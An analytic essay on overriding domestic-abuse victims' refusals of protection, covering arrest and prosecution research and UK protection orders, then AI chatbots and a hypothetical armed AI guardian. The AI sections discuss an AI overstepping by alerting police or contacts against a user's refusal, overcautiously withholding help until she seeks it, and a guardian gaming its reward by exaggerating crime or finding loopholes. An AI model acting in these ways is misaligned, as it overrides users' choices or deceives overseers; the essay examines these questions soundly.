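Police officers often arrive at a house to find a bruised woman who asks them not to arrest her husband. Since the 1980s, many governments have told police and prosecutors to act against the attacker whether or not the victim agrees. Researchers have tracked what happened to thousands of couples afterward.

Arresting an attacker is easier to justify than shooting him. He may spend only a night in a cell, and Parry would permit minor force to prevent an injustice even when the victim has validly refused help. But the force must also be safe for her. If arresting her husband makes him more likely to beat her next month, the police are exposing her to a risk she has declined. Even Bowen's weak version of the consent requirement forbids that, unless someone else's safety justifies it.

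### How the state can act without her consent

Some American states have mandatory arrest laws, which require officers to arrest a suspect if they have good reason to believe he has assaulted his partner. These laws take the decision away from both the officers and the victim. Other states prefer arrest without requiring it, or leave the decision to the officer.

In no-drop prosecution, the prosecutor continues the case after the victim asks to end it, relying if necessary on photographs, medical records or a recording of her emergency call. Under the strictest policies, the prosecutor can compel her to testify.

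In England and Wales, the police and courts can also impose protection orders that the victim doesn't want. Under section 24 of the *Domestic Abuse Act 2021*, a senior police officer considering an emergency notice against a suspected abuser must take reasonable steps to find out what the victim thinks. Under section 33, a court considering a longer order must take account of any opinion of hers that it knows about. Neither section requires her consent. By contrast, under the Scottish Act on adults at risk, a sheriff who knows that the adult has refused can override her only after finding that she was unduly pressured to refuse.

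Domestic Abuse Protection Orders became available in every police area in England and Wales on 25 November 2026, after two years of pilots, according to Barrister Magazine's *Domestic Abuse Protection Orders roll out nationally* (2026). The Home Office's *Strongest ever protections for domestic abuse victims rolled out* explains that a court can order an abuser out of the home he shares with the victim for as long as necessary to keep her safe. If he breaches the order, he can go to prison for up to five years.

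The main guidance on unwilling victims comes from the High Court's *Chief Constable of Cleveland Police v Barry Jemmett* (2024), which concerned an older type of protection order that lasted 28 days at most. Weightmans' *Domestic violence protection orders when the victim is not supportive* gives the facts. Jemmett's long-term partner said that he had bitten her, that she had hit him, and that he had headbutted her a week earlier. It was the ninth incident the police had recorded. She refused to make a complaint or let officers photograph her injuries. A district judge accepted that Jemmett had been violent but declined to make the order because the partner did not want help and had not used it in the past.

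Mr Justice Fordham held that the district judge had made a legal mistake. KBW Chambers' *High Court gives important guidance on police applications for DVPOs* (2024) quotes his reasons. He said that a short order keeps the victim safe for a few weeks and gives her a protected period in which to make her own decisions, and that it does both even if the court expects her to go straight back to her partner. He added that a court should never present its decision as her responsibility.

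A man who knows that his partner can't stop an order has less reason to bully her into trying. But the court still has to consider her opinion, so he has some reason to pressure her into opposing the order. To remove that motive completely, Parliament would have to tell courts to ignore her opinion, and they would then miss what she knows about the danger.

The argument about time to think is much weaker for a long order. KBW Chambers' *Successful Appeal Secures Six‑Month Domestic Abuse Protection Order* describes a case under the new Act in which magistrates refused an order after the victim retracted her account. The Crown Court decided that the magistrates had given her retraction too much weight, and the police obtained a six-month order. A few weeks apart may help a victim decide whether to stay with her partner, but an order that keeps them apart for months after she has decided to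 stay needs a different justification, such as the danger to her children.

English criminal courts have treated a similar refusal very differently. Weightmans cites a line of cases ending in 2012 in which judges struck out criminal restraining orders that would have ended a relationship against the victim's express wishes. The judges refused to protect victims from the consequences of their own free decisions. Fordham distinguished these cases partly because the order against Jemmett was so short. That reasoning is hard to apply to orders with no fixed limit.

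### How many victims object to an order

In *Ensuring Safety*, Whittle (2025) examined all 535 emergency notices that one English police force issued in 2019 under the older scheme. The police recorded that 47 per cent of victims supported the notice and 38 per cent did not; the records were unclear for the rest. When the abuser was a relative rather than a partner, 69 per cent of victims supported the notice.

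In 19 of the 34 cases in which adult children attacked a parent, the parent declined to support a prosecution but wanted the notice. Only six parents wanted both. A mother who won't help convict her son may still want him out of the house for a month, so the police shouldn't treat her refusal of one kind of protection as a refusal of every kind.

Courts made orders in 478 of the cases. The police recorded breaches of 21 per cent of the orders that victims supported and 22 per cent of those they opposed. This suggests that an order can work without the victim's support, but it is weak evidence, because a woman who never wanted the order is unlikely to report her partner for coming home. Whittle thinks officers in this force may have found such breaches by making welfare visits. Even if they did, a breach may be anything from a friendly phone call to a beating, so similar breach rates don't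 show that the two groups were equally safe.

The new orders have not stopped abusers from returning either. The Ministry of Justice told Channel 4 News' *Explained* that abusers had already breached 40 per cent of the new orders in Greater Manchester. This figure is not directly comparable with Whittle's, because the new orders last longer, which gives abusers more time to breach them.

### The Minneapolis experiment and its replications

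Arrest laws spread partly because of an experiment that ran in Minneapolis from early 1981 to mid-1982. *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984) describes it as the first controlled test of the effects of arrest for any crime. A lottery determined whether officers were to arrest the suspect, give the couple advice, or order the suspect to leave for eight hours. The experiment covered minor assaults in which both people were still present when the police arrived. *Specific Deterrent Effects of Arrest for Domestic Assault* (Berk and Sherman, 1984) explains that it excluded cases with life-threatening or severe injuries.

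The researchers followed 314 cases for six months, using police records and interviews with victims. The table gives the percentage of suspects who were violent again.

| Police response | According to police records | According to victims |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 10% | 19% |
| Advice | 19% | 37% |
| Ordering the suspect to leave | 24% | 33% |

Arrest did best on both measures, although many victims could not be found or declined to be interviewed. Sherman and Cohn later surveyed police departments in 117 American cities for *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy*, and more than a third of those that replied said the experiment had influenced their policy.

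The experiment didn't test the effect of overriding a refusal. The lottery determined whether officers arrested the suspect, and the researchers did not compare victims who wanted an arrest with victims who opposed one. Officers could depart from the lottery if a victim kept demanding an arrest, but not if a victim begged them not to make one.

One finding does suggest that the victim's influence matters. Among arrested men, repeat violence was less common when the victim thought the officers had taken time to listen to her. Sherman and Berk suggested that listening showed the suspect that she had some power over what the police did. But whether officers listened was not randomized, and they may have found it easier to listen in calmer homes.

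Researchers repeated the experiment in six other places between 1985 and 1990, with mixed results. VAWnet, an online library on violence against women, reports that arrest did no better than the alternatives in Omaha, Charlotte and Milwaukee. Some studies found that arrest deterred suspects at first but the effect often faded within a year. In Milwaukee, arrest seemed to deter employed men but make unemployed men more violent.

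A later analysis combined the five replications that had published results. Victims reported somewhat less violence after an arrest, but the difference in police records was small enough to be due to chance. Most suspects did not attack the same victim again during the follow-up, whether or not the police had arrested them. On average, arrest probably prevents some violence, but much less than the Minneapolis results suggested.

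A law that requires arrest in every case may also change who calls the police. None of these experiments can detect that, because they randomized cases only after somebody had called. This limit matters more for mandatory laws than the size of the effect.

### Deaths among victims in Milwaukee

Sherman and Harris (2015) checked which victims from the Milwaukee experiment had died. In 1987 and 1988, police had either arrested or warned the abusers of 1,125 victims, again by lottery. Twenty-three years later, the death rate was 64 per cent higher among victims whose partners had been arrested (about 93 per 1,000) than among those whose partners had been warned (57 per 1,000).

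Only three of the deaths were murders. Most of the others were from heart disease and other illnesses, so the explanation is not that arrested men came back and killed their partners. Seeing a partner taken to jail might cause lasting stress, and his arrest might cost the household its income, but the experiment did not measure either.

The result deserves more attention than an ordinary comparison of death records because a lottery made the two groups similar at the start. It is still uncertain, since the data are compatible with an increase as small as 2 per cent or a death rate more than two and a half times as high. Nobody has replicated the finding, and it would be surprising if one brief arrest affected deaths from illness two decades later.

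Arrest increased mortality by 98 per cent among Black victims and by 9 per cent among white victims. Columbia Public Health cites these figures to argue that the United States urgently needs to re-evaluate mandatory arrest. However, there were far fewer white victims, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a large increase. The figures justify investigating racial differences but do not establish how large those differences are.

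If the main result is right, it weakens the case for overriding a refusal when the force is minor. A night in jail may be a small harm to the attacker, but it is not minor for the victim if it shortens her life. But the lottery varied only whether the attacker was arrested, not whether the victim had a say in it, so a victim who wanted her partner arrested might face the same danger as one who objected.

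### Letting victims drop the charges

*Indianapolis Domestic Violence Prosecution Experiment* (Ford and Regoli, 1993) came closer to testing control. It covered men charged with minor assaults on their wives or girlfriends in 1986 and 1987. The police had arrested 198 of them at the scene. In the other 480 cases, the victim had gone to the prosecutor's office herself and sworn a complaint.

According to the *Indianapolis Domestic Violence Prosecution Experiment* final report, a lottery assigned each case a recommended outcome. The prosecutor could send the man to counselling instead of trying him, seek a conviction with counselling as a condition of probation, or seek another sentence such as a fine or jail. The victim could not drop the charges on any of these tracks. In cases that victims had started, the lottery could also assign a fourth track that let them drop the charges, and a second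 lottery decided whether the court would summon the man or issue a warrant for his arrest.

The researchers followed each case for six months after it ended in court. When the court had issued a warrant, women who were free to drop the charges were less likely to suffer further violence than women who were not. Women who could have dropped the charges but chose to continue were the safest, while those who dropped them gained no such protection.

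The lottery determined which women could drop the charges, and those women then chose whether to do so. Those who continued may have had less dangerous partners or somewhere else to live, so their lower risk doesn't show that they were right to continue. It is fairer to compare everyone who could drop the charges with everyone who couldn't, and that comparison favours giving victims the choice. Ford's explanation is that a woman who controls the prosecution can use it to bargain with her partner. She can tell him that she will drop the case if he moves out and continue if he doesn't, which she couldn't do under a no-drop policy.

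This is the best experimental evidence on the question, but it comes from a single city in the 1980s. It is also weak evidence about women who never wanted a prosecution, because every woman who could choose whether to drop the charges had already asked the prosecutor to act. The no-drop tracks overrode women who had changed their minds, while a mandatory arrest law can override someone who has objected from the start.

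Milwaukee later tried prosecuting more cases in which the victim was reluctant. Its district attorney had usually rejected a case if the victim did not attend a meeting about the charges, but in the mid-1990s he began to accept many more of these cases. Cases then took longer, the conviction rate fell, more defendants committed crimes before trial, and victims became less satisfied. The extra cases had also overloaded the court, so the delays may have done more harm than the victims' loss of control. A prosecutor who intends to proceed without victims' cooperation at least needs enough staff to do it quickly.

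### Whether victims stop calling the police

A victim who expects to lose control of a case may decide not to call the police. The economist Radha Iyengar used this idea to explain her 2009 finding that killings by intimate partners increased in states that adopted mandatory arrest laws.

She starts from the fact that an abuser's risk of arrest depends both on the chance that someone reports him and on the chance that the police then arrest him. If victims report 40 of every 100 assaults and the police make an arrest in half of the reported cases, an abuser has a 20 per cent chance of arrest each time. A new law that makes arrest certain after a report would raise the risk to 40 per cent if victims keep calling as often. If they report only 15 assaults in 100, the risk would fall to 15 per cent. The law would then deter less than the old policy did, even if arrest deterred every man who experienced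 it.

This would reconcile the Minneapolis results with an increase in killings, but the increase is doubtful. Chin and Cunningham updated the classification of the state laws and compared changes in killings between states that had adopted different kinds. They found no evidence that mandatory arrest laws increased killings by partners, and some evidence that discretionary laws, which allowed but did not require arrest, reduced killings of current and former spouses.

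The classification matters because state laws do not divide neatly into mandatory, preferred and discretionary. Sherman and Harris write that more than half of state legislatures adopted mandatory arrest in the 1980s, while a count from the early 1990s gives about fifteen states. Zeoli, Norris and Brenner had already examined, in *Mandatory, Preferred, or Discretionary* (2011), how classifying the laws differently changes estimates of their effect on killings. Chin and Cunningham's later and more careful coding makes Iyengar's result a poor basis for policy. Their own result doesn't show that police should follow victims' wishes either, because a discretionary law lets the officer decide.

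Evidence on no-drop prosecution points in the other direction. Economists who compared places with and without these policies estimated that the policies increased emergency calls about domestic violence by 14 per cent. The economists also predicted, and found, that fewer men were killed by their partners under these policies. Their explanation is that some women want to leave while they are frightened or angry but know that they will later forgive the man. A policy that stops them from dropping the case lets them commit to leaving before that happens, and a woman who can leave this way has less reason to kill her partner.

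More calls could also mean more violence, and the estimate does not come from random assignment. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a general claim that victims stop calling when they lose control. Some victims may call because the decision will not be theirs, while others may stay silent for the same reason, and an average can hide many who stay silent. Victims also have many other reasons not to call. *Personal and Structural Barriers Reporting Intimate Partner Violence to the Police* (2026), a systematic review, examines how these barriers are connected.

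The economists' explanation also affects what counts as overriding a refusal. If a woman calls the police knowing that she won't be able to drop the case, she has chosen in advance to have her later refusal ignored. A prosecutor who continues is then following her earlier decision instead of her later one. That reasoning doesn't apply when a neighbour made the call, or when the woman called only to have the police stop a beating.

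### Pressure, retaliation and the arrest of victims

Advocates of mandatory policies say that taking the decision away from the victim protects her, because her attacker gains less by threatening her if she can't stop the prosecution. This argument is strongest when he knows the rule and the prosecutor can prove the case without her. If the case depends on her testimony, he can still frighten her into changing her story. And if the police will always arrest him once they arrive, he has more reason to stop her from calling them.

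The second argument is that other people need protection too. Children were present in about a third of Whittle's cases, and a violent man may go on to hurt his next partner. A victim can exclude only her own good, not theirs, as a reason for protecting her. The Domestic Abuse Act accordingly requires courts to consider the welfare of any child whose interests are relevant. But this argument supports action only where someone else is actually in danger, not a rule that treats a childless couple the same way.

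Critics of no-drop policies argue that a woman whose partner has controlled her for years is unlikely to regain her confidence if a prosecutor takes control instead. *Evidence‐Based and Victim‐Centered Prosecutorial Policies* collects this and other objections, including the risks that the man will retaliate and that officials will punish a victim who won't cooperate. A prosecutor who jails a woman for refusing to testify is no longer protecting her.

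Arrest may provoke retaliation, though the evidence does not isolate this effect well. In *Exposure Reduction or Retaliation*, Dugan, Nagin and Rosenfeld compared killings by partners with the services and legal policies available in 48 large American cities between 1976 and 1996. Some measures were associated with fewer killings and others with more. They suggest that the harmful measures provoked the man without doing enough to keep him away from the victim. If so, arresting him briefly and then letting him return home is particularly dangerous.

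Mandatory policies can also lead the police to arrest the victim, which gives her good reason not to call them again. *Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (McCloskey and Rajan, 2007) reviews studies of arrest rates after the reforms and describes a rise in arrests of victims, which it connects with confusion about the laws. Jemmett's partner, for example, told the police that she had hit him, and an officer under orders to arrest anyone who had committed an assault might have arrested them both.

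Research since the original experiments has not resolved the dispute. *Generalized and racialized consequences of the police response to intimate partner violence* (2024), a systematic review, finds mixed evidence on whether policing reduces later violence by the same person, and much less research on its wider effects. Researchers still need an experiment that privately records whether each victim wants an arrest before randomly assigning cases. They could then compare the effect of arrest on victims who wanted it with its effect on those who refused. To learn whether losing control of the case discourages victims from calling the police, they would also have to assign different policies to whole districts and follow people who never called.

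Prosecutors don't have to give every victim the same amount of control. A woman who makes a complaint could decide, alone with an adviser, whether to keep the power to drop it later. If she expects her partner to frighten her into changing her mind, she could give up that power, and the prosecutor could tell him she no longer has it. Another woman might keep it, perhaps to bargain with her partner. Prosecutors would still need another reason, such as danger to a child, to proceed against the wishes of a woman who had never wanted a case.

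## AI services that act to protect a user who has said no

A victim who won't call the police may still tell a chatbot what is happening. Suppose Ruth, an adult, writes that her partner, now asleep upstairs, has hit her again. She asks whether a rib that hurts when she breathes needs an X-ray, and she asks the chatbot not to alert anyone. The chatbot can't restrain her partner, but if its maker has connected it to a phone line or an email account, it could contact someone who can.

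It has five main options, from the least intrusive to the most:

1. Answer her question and explain where she could get help.
2. Keep urging her to get that help after she has said no.
3. Refuse to help her with anything else until she does.
4. Tell a friend or relative.
5. Call the police.

### Which responses need her consent

The chatbot doesn't need Ruth's consent to give her advice. She asked it not to alert anyone, and telling her about a helpline alerts nobody. Information also helps make her refusal valid. If she thinks her only alternative to staying is to sleep in her car, the chatbot should tell her that a court may be able to order her partner out of the house.

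After Ruth refuses protection, an AI service can reasonably give her one reminder, as a worried friend would. New facts can justify another, for instance if she mentions that her partner has bought a gun. But a service that ends every message with a reminder is pressuring her to change her answer, and it should stop the reminders if she asks.

Refusing other help until the user accepts protection is worse. Suppose Ruth asks for help with a job application, and the chatbot replies that it will help once she has rung the helpline. The company may not owe her that help, just as Sally had every right to buy up the chocolate that Tony wanted. But withholding it to make Ruth ring interferes, for her own good, with a choice that is hers. It is also a foolish way to protect her, because earning her own wage might let her leave.

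An AI service needs the user's consent to tell a friend or relative about her situation, because doing so reveals something private and could put her in danger. The friend or relative might confront her partner or let something slip, and the disclosure can't be undone. Even Bowen's weak version of the consent requirement forbids exposing her to that risk for her own good.

Calling the police has the same faults, but the case for it is stronger. The injustice of the beatings is still a reason to act even though Ruth has refused help. A neighbour who heard a beating through the wall might act on that reason, since a night in a cell is a fairly small harm to the attacker. The case for the chatbot calling is weaker, because it would be using something Ruth had said in confidence and has almost no way to find out whether police at the door would make her safer. If her partner is also hurting her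 son, the boy's safety might justify the call, since he hasn't refused protection.

The most intrusive response can be safer than a less intrusive one. Ruth, for example, may be safer with a police officer than with a contact who turns out to be her partner's brother.

### What OpenAI's model may do

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has one set of rules for what the model may do in a conversation and another for what its staff may do afterwards. The rules for the model are in the *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells the model to try to prevent imminent harm without "overstepping".

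One of its examples is close to Ruth's case. A user is frightened because someone is hanging around outside her home late at night and won't leave. The approved reply tells her to call the emergency services. In the disapproved reply, the model says it is contacting the police for her, which OpenAI labels "Overstepping". Ruth has an even stronger claim that the model should leave the call to her, because she has said no, while this user has only asked what to do.

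The document also requires the model to stay within the scope of action it has agreed with the user, and makes no exception for steps that seem to be in her best interest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added this rule in September 2025, as its models began to do more than chat. Another rule bars the model from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, and mentions whistleblowing and vigilantism. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model may suggest what to say but may never message the colleague on its own initiative.

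These rules are stricter than Parry's version of the consent requirement, under which a rescuer may act unless the victim has validly refused. OpenAI's model may act only if somebody with authority over it has ordered or approved the action. Parry rejected similar wording because rescuers would have to leave an unconscious man to die. If Ruth collapsed during a conversation and had never mentioned emergencies, the rule on scope would not permit the model to call an ambulance.

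OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, defends the general policy by explaining that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own, partly because OpenAI values human autonomy. This makes more sense for a chatbot than for a passer-by. A passer-by who sees a woman lying on the floor has little reason to wait for instructions, but a chatbot user who has stopped typing may have gone to bed.

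The *Model Spec* mostly rules out making other help conditional as well. The model should turn down a request only when a higher rule requires it, and should never change the subject or end the conversation when a user talks about her mental health. But the document lets the model withhold an answer based on a guess. In one example, a user has lost his job, can't pay his rent, and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply offers crisis support and does not answer the question, although he has not mentioned suicide. If he only wanted to tie down a load, this does him little harm, since he can ask a shop.

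OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 18 August 2026. Its published summaries of the revisions list new rules for teenagers and for false premises in users' questions, but no change to the rules on scope.

### What OpenAI's staff may do

Ruth could easily misunderstand her position if she read only the rules for the model. According to the same document, OpenAI automatically monitors conversations and may refer some cases to the police after a person reviews them.

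OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes what happens when software detects a user who is planning to harm others. A small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) states more firmly that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It adds that a risk can meet this standard even if the user has not discussed a target, a weapon or a time.

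In both posts, the users OpenAI may report to the police are those who might harm others. Ruth is the one being harmed, and her partner may not have an account. If he has one and types that he is going to beat her tonight, OpenAI might report him. Ruth's refusal would not affect that decision, because the reviewers reading his conversation would probably not know about it. Whether OpenAI reports the abuse could therefore depend on which of them typed about it.

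That is less arbitrary than it sounds, because a report based on his threats doesn't use anything she said in confidence, and he has no claim to have his plans kept secret. But the report could still put her at risk, particularly if he assumes she called.

Neither post deals with a user who reports violence against herself and refuses help. Staff might still read her conversation. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that the company may send threats to someone's life for human review. A reviewer who reads her messages and does nothing puts her in no danger, but she asked that nobody know. The chatbot should not promise her complete secrecy. It could tell her that it won't contact anyone itself, but that company staff sometimes read conversations about violence.

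### When nobody else is the attacker

Most of OpenAI's rules on alerting people close to a user concern self-harm. Self-harm differs morally from an attack by someone else because there is no attacker to stop and no injustice to prevent. The main reason to intervene is the user's own good, and on Parry's account a valid refusal excludes that reason. Danger to the user's dependants may still be a reason to intervene, but if an adult with no dependants validly refuses help, a rescuer could in principle have no strong reason to act.

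In practice, a rescuer has more cause to doubt a refusal from someone who is suicidal than from someone whose partner is violent. A suicidal crisis can distort a person's judgement, and it may pass. An alert about suicide is also less likely to provoke someone else into violence. A friend who learns that Ruth is suicidal can go and sit with her, but if he goes because he has learned that her partner beats her, his visit may provoke another beating.

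For adults, OpenAI has answered this mainly by asking in advance. In August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and was considering a feature that would contact someone the user had chosen. It released that feature the following May. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept.
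2. If software detects a serious sign of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first.
3. Trained staff review the conversation, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm has come up, with advice on how to talk about it but no transcript.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time. A victim might similarly choose whether to keep the power to drop charges, but a prosecutor could hold her to that choice. A user who removes the contact during a crisis has withdrawn her agreement, even if she set up the feature, when calmer, for just such a crisis. OpenAI could delay the removal, but only for users who had asked for a waiting period.

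The announcement doesn't explain what happens at the second step if the user has kept the contact but objects when ChatGPT warns her. Her earlier agreement covers the alert, so reviewers who think the crisis has impaired her judgement have some basis for sending it. If she writes that she has just quarrelled with this contact and wants a different friend told, they should listen, because she is still accepting help.

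For someone like Ruth, whom she names as her contact matters more than whether she names one. Many people would name their partner. If Ruth did so before the violence began, and later writes that she can't go on, the alert would go to the man who is hitting her. It would not include her words, but he would learn from it that she has been confiding in somebody. A reviewer who has read the conversation should hold back the alert, and software could ask users from time to time whether they still trust their contact.

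### Teenagers and their parents

OpenAI gives much less weight to a teenager's refusal than to an adult's. Altman described its approach as "Treat our adult users like adults", but wrote that for teenagers the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. If a user under 18 is having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the user's parents. If it can't reach them and harm is imminent, it will contact the authorities.

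OpenAI introduced the feature for parents in autumn 2025. It applies when parents have linked their account to their child's. When reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parents by email, text message and phone notification unless the *parents* have opted out. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI admits that some alerts will be false alarms, but considers it better to alert a parent than to stay silent. At the time, the company was still working out when to contact the police if no parent answered.

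That policy amounts to a judgement that failing to spot a teenager in danger is much worse than overriding the refusal of one who is safe. This is reasonable for a thirteen-year-old, but harder to defend for a seventeen-year-old who calmly explains why she doesn't want her mother told, and who may be more competent than many adults in a crisis. A fixed age is still easier to apply than a test of competence, which reviewers would have to carry out on people they had never met.

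The company also has to guess users' ages. Altman described software that estimates age from how a person uses ChatGPT, and said users would get the under-18 version when there was doubt. In some places they might have to show identification. An adult who has refused protection could therefore be placed under the teenage rules because of how she writes.

The *Model Spec* has included principles for teenagers since December 2025. Under these principles, the model should refuse to help them hide harm and should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. According to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, the model should urge them to contact emergency services themselves when the danger is imminent. If a teenage girl's boyfriend hits her, the model could advise her on how to tell someone but should not help her make up an excuse for the bruise.

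Alerting parents works badly when a parent is the attacker. A fifteen-year-old whose stepfather beats her may well show acute distress, and an alert would go to the home where he beats her. Her refusal to have a parent told is probably the most useful information the reviewers have. They should look for an adult outside the home, even though telling a parent is the right rule for most families.

| OpenAI's rule | Whom it covers | Who may hear | The user's say |
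|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec*, October 2025 | All users | Nobody, if the model would have to act outside the agreed scope | She has to agree to the action |
| Police referral, August 2025, restated April 2026 | Users who may harm others | Police | None stated |
| Parental alerts, autumn 2025 | Teenagers with linked accounts who show acute distress | Parents | Parents can opt out |
| Trusted Contact, May 2026 | Adults at risk of self-harm who have opted in | One adult they chose | She can remove the contact |

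### How well the models follow these rules

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will respect a refusal. In OpenAI's tests of how consistently its models follow the *Model Spec*, GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. The tests cover everything in the document, including tone and personality, so a model could score 87 per cent and still do badly on the few rules that matter to Ruth.

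OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies over 25 per cent less often than GPT-4o. That figure doesn't separate responses that did too little from those that did too much. A model that discussed suicide methods less often but lectured more people who were merely sad could score better overall despite being more paternalistic.

A better test would use pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user asks the model not to alert anyone. The researchers would give the model a working tool for messaging a contact and record which of the five responses it gave. They would also need cases where the user had clearly written the refusal under threat, since a model that honoured every refusal would fail those users. Some conversations should be long, because OpenAI has found that its safeguards can weaken after many messages, and a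 victim may take weeks to describe what is happening to her.

### What the chatbot cannot check

A neighbour at Ruth's door could see whether she was bleeding, hear her partner's voice, and ask her to step outside. The chatbot has only the user's text. A user who writes that her partner beats her every night may mean that he wins at a board game, may be drafting a novel, or may have invented the story to send police to a former boyfriend's house.

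An AI service also can't verify who is refusing. The words "don't tell anyone" might come from Ruth's partner, who has picked up her phone. If Ruth writes them herself, he may be reading over her shoulder or may go through her messages later. In *DL*, a social worker who visited the house couldn't decide whether the parents were acting freely. A model with only a few paragraphs of text is unlikely to do better, and it shouldn't treat the ordinary signs of an unhappy relationship as proof of undue pressure.

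An AI service sometimes doesn't know the user's address. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, a news report on the August 2025 policy, noted that OpenAI could involve the police where the user lives only if the user had shared her location. Without a current address, the service can lose time by calling the wrong police force or frighten whoever now lives at the user's old address.

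The chatbot has one advantage over the neighbour: Ruth may tell it things she has told nobody else. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that appear only over a long conversation or several separate ones. Ruth's conversations could show that she refuses help whenever her partner is at home and asks about refuges whenever he is away. The best use of this pattern is to ask her about it while he is out. Using it to justify a call she has forbidden would mean treating what she said in confidence as evidence against her own judgement.

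The *Model Spec* already tells a model watching through a camera to wait for evidence before speaking up. If a user leaves a pan on a lit stove and walks out of view, the model should say nothing until black smoke appears. For Ruth, the equivalent would be a message that her partner is breaking down the bathroom door. The model should then tell her to call for help at once, whatever she asked for an hour earlier. A button that places the call would let her change her mind without having to explain. OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to add one-click access to emergency services.

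### One policy for millions of users

The neighbour would make one mistake by misjudging Ruth, but a company that builds the same misjudgement into its software repeats it in every similar conversation. Even a rare error therefore affects many people.

In an invented example, a million users tell a chatbot about a violent partner, and 10,000 of them are likely to suffer serious injury within a day. Software that detects 90 per cent of those 10,000 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag 9,000 people correctly and 49,500 by mistake. If human reviewers then dismissed nine in ten of the false alarms and one in ten of the real ones, 8,100 correct alerts and 4,950 mistaken ones would remain. The reviewers might not do that well, because they would be reading the same text as the software.

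Those figures measure only whether the user is in danger, and a user in danger may still have refused validly. If half of the 8,100 had refused validly, and nobody else was at risk, fewer than one alert in three would go to someone who was in danger and had not validly refused. Better detection of violence would not fix this, because it would not help anyone tell a free refusal from one made out of fear. A policy of alerting the police also affects users whom the software never flags, since some would stop confiding in the chatbot once they heard about it.

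Abusers can also learn whether a chatbot calls the police. A man who knows that it does will check his partner's phone for it or forbid her to use it. He has less to fear from a chatbot that he knows never calls them, so she still has a source of advice.

Unlike a rescuer at the lift, the company has time to ask people before they are in danger. It could extend the idea behind Trusted Contact to violence by others. An adult could name a person outside the home, choose which events should trigger a message, and decide whether a later refusal should stop it. She might also set an ordinary-looking phrase that means "I can't talk, send someone", so that she could ask for help without alerting a partner who was watching. The setting would have to be hard for him to find, though, and announcing the feature to all users would also tell him that it exists.

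## An AI that defends a population when some people refuse

An AI that guards a whole city cannot adjust its protection for each resident as easily as a chatbot can adjust its settings for each user. For example, shooting a gunman in a crowded street protects everyone there, including people who didn't want him shot.

Suppose a city of a million people puts an AI in charge of cameras and armed drones and gives it two rules. It may use force only against attackers who are liable to that force, and it must never violate anyone's rights. These rules would prevent most of what people fear from an armed machine, but it is less clear that they would help the pacifist in the lift.

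### What a check for rights violations misses

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose something close to the second rule. They want AI systems to respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference, such as the right to life and the right not to be tortured. The owner chooses the system's goal, but the system estimates how likely each plan is to violate someone's rights and drops any plan whose probability exceeds a very low threshold. They set aside military and security uses, so applying their idea to an armed guardian extends it beyond what they proposed.

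A guardian built this way would probably shoot the man with the saw. He is liable and the bullet endangers nobody else, so shooting him violates nobody's rights. Bowen's weak consent requirement permits the shot, but his strong one forbids it. A system that checks only for rights violations could easily miss the difference, because on the strong version the shot is wrong for lack of a good enough reason to fire.

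Training the system on court decisions would not reliably help. Bajgar and Horenovsky count behaviour as respecting human rights if a chosen court system would judge that it does, and they suggest past cases as one source of training data. A guardian trained on English law would probably learn that it may shoot the man with the saw whatever the pacifist wants. One trained on German law might learn not to shoot, but it would learn this only as a rule that protects the attacker.

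*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for an agent that follows moral rules whatever the results, but these rules do not seem to settle whether the agent may defend someone who refuses protection. The constitution forbids treating people merely as instruments of others' goals, which resembles Parry's idea that nobody may use a person's good for a purpose he rejects. But saving a man's life hardly treats him *merely* as an instrument. The constitution also lets the agent pursue its own ends as long as it breaks no constraint. That permission is sensible for choosing a career, but on Parry's view killing even a liable person requires a strong reason, which the permission does not provide.

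The designers could add a right not to be defended against one's will, but it would be too strong if it had no exceptions. One pacifist could stop the guardian from saving everyone else in the lift, even if the rescue required only spraining the attacker's wrist.

Changing the system's goal would be better. If the guardian earns a point for each life it saves, it should earn nothing for saving someone who has validly refused. It should also lose points for harming an attacker, and most for killing one, because otherwise the slightest remaining reason would be enough for it to fire. The penalties should allow it to sprain an attacker's wrist just to prevent a murder, but not to kill for that reason alone.

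A problem with this solution is that the guardian would earn more points if fewer people refused. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for giving AI systems absolute prohibitions, which no amount of good can override, but warns that a system will be motivated to look for loopholes in them. An AI forbidden to kill people might instead make them so miserable that they kill themselves. A guardian might similarly exaggerate the crime rate to frighten people into accepting protection, or classify firm pacifists as confused. Somebody other than the guardian should therefore decide which refusals are valid.

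### A million people under threat

If the guardian may not infringe an innocent person's rights for any reason, it may not kill even one bystander to save the whole city. The constitution in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* also forbids this killing, since it bars an agent from breaking a moral constraint even to prevent worse violations by others. Barrington's practical reason for such a ban is that an AI that concludes it should kill millions of innocent people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to be right.

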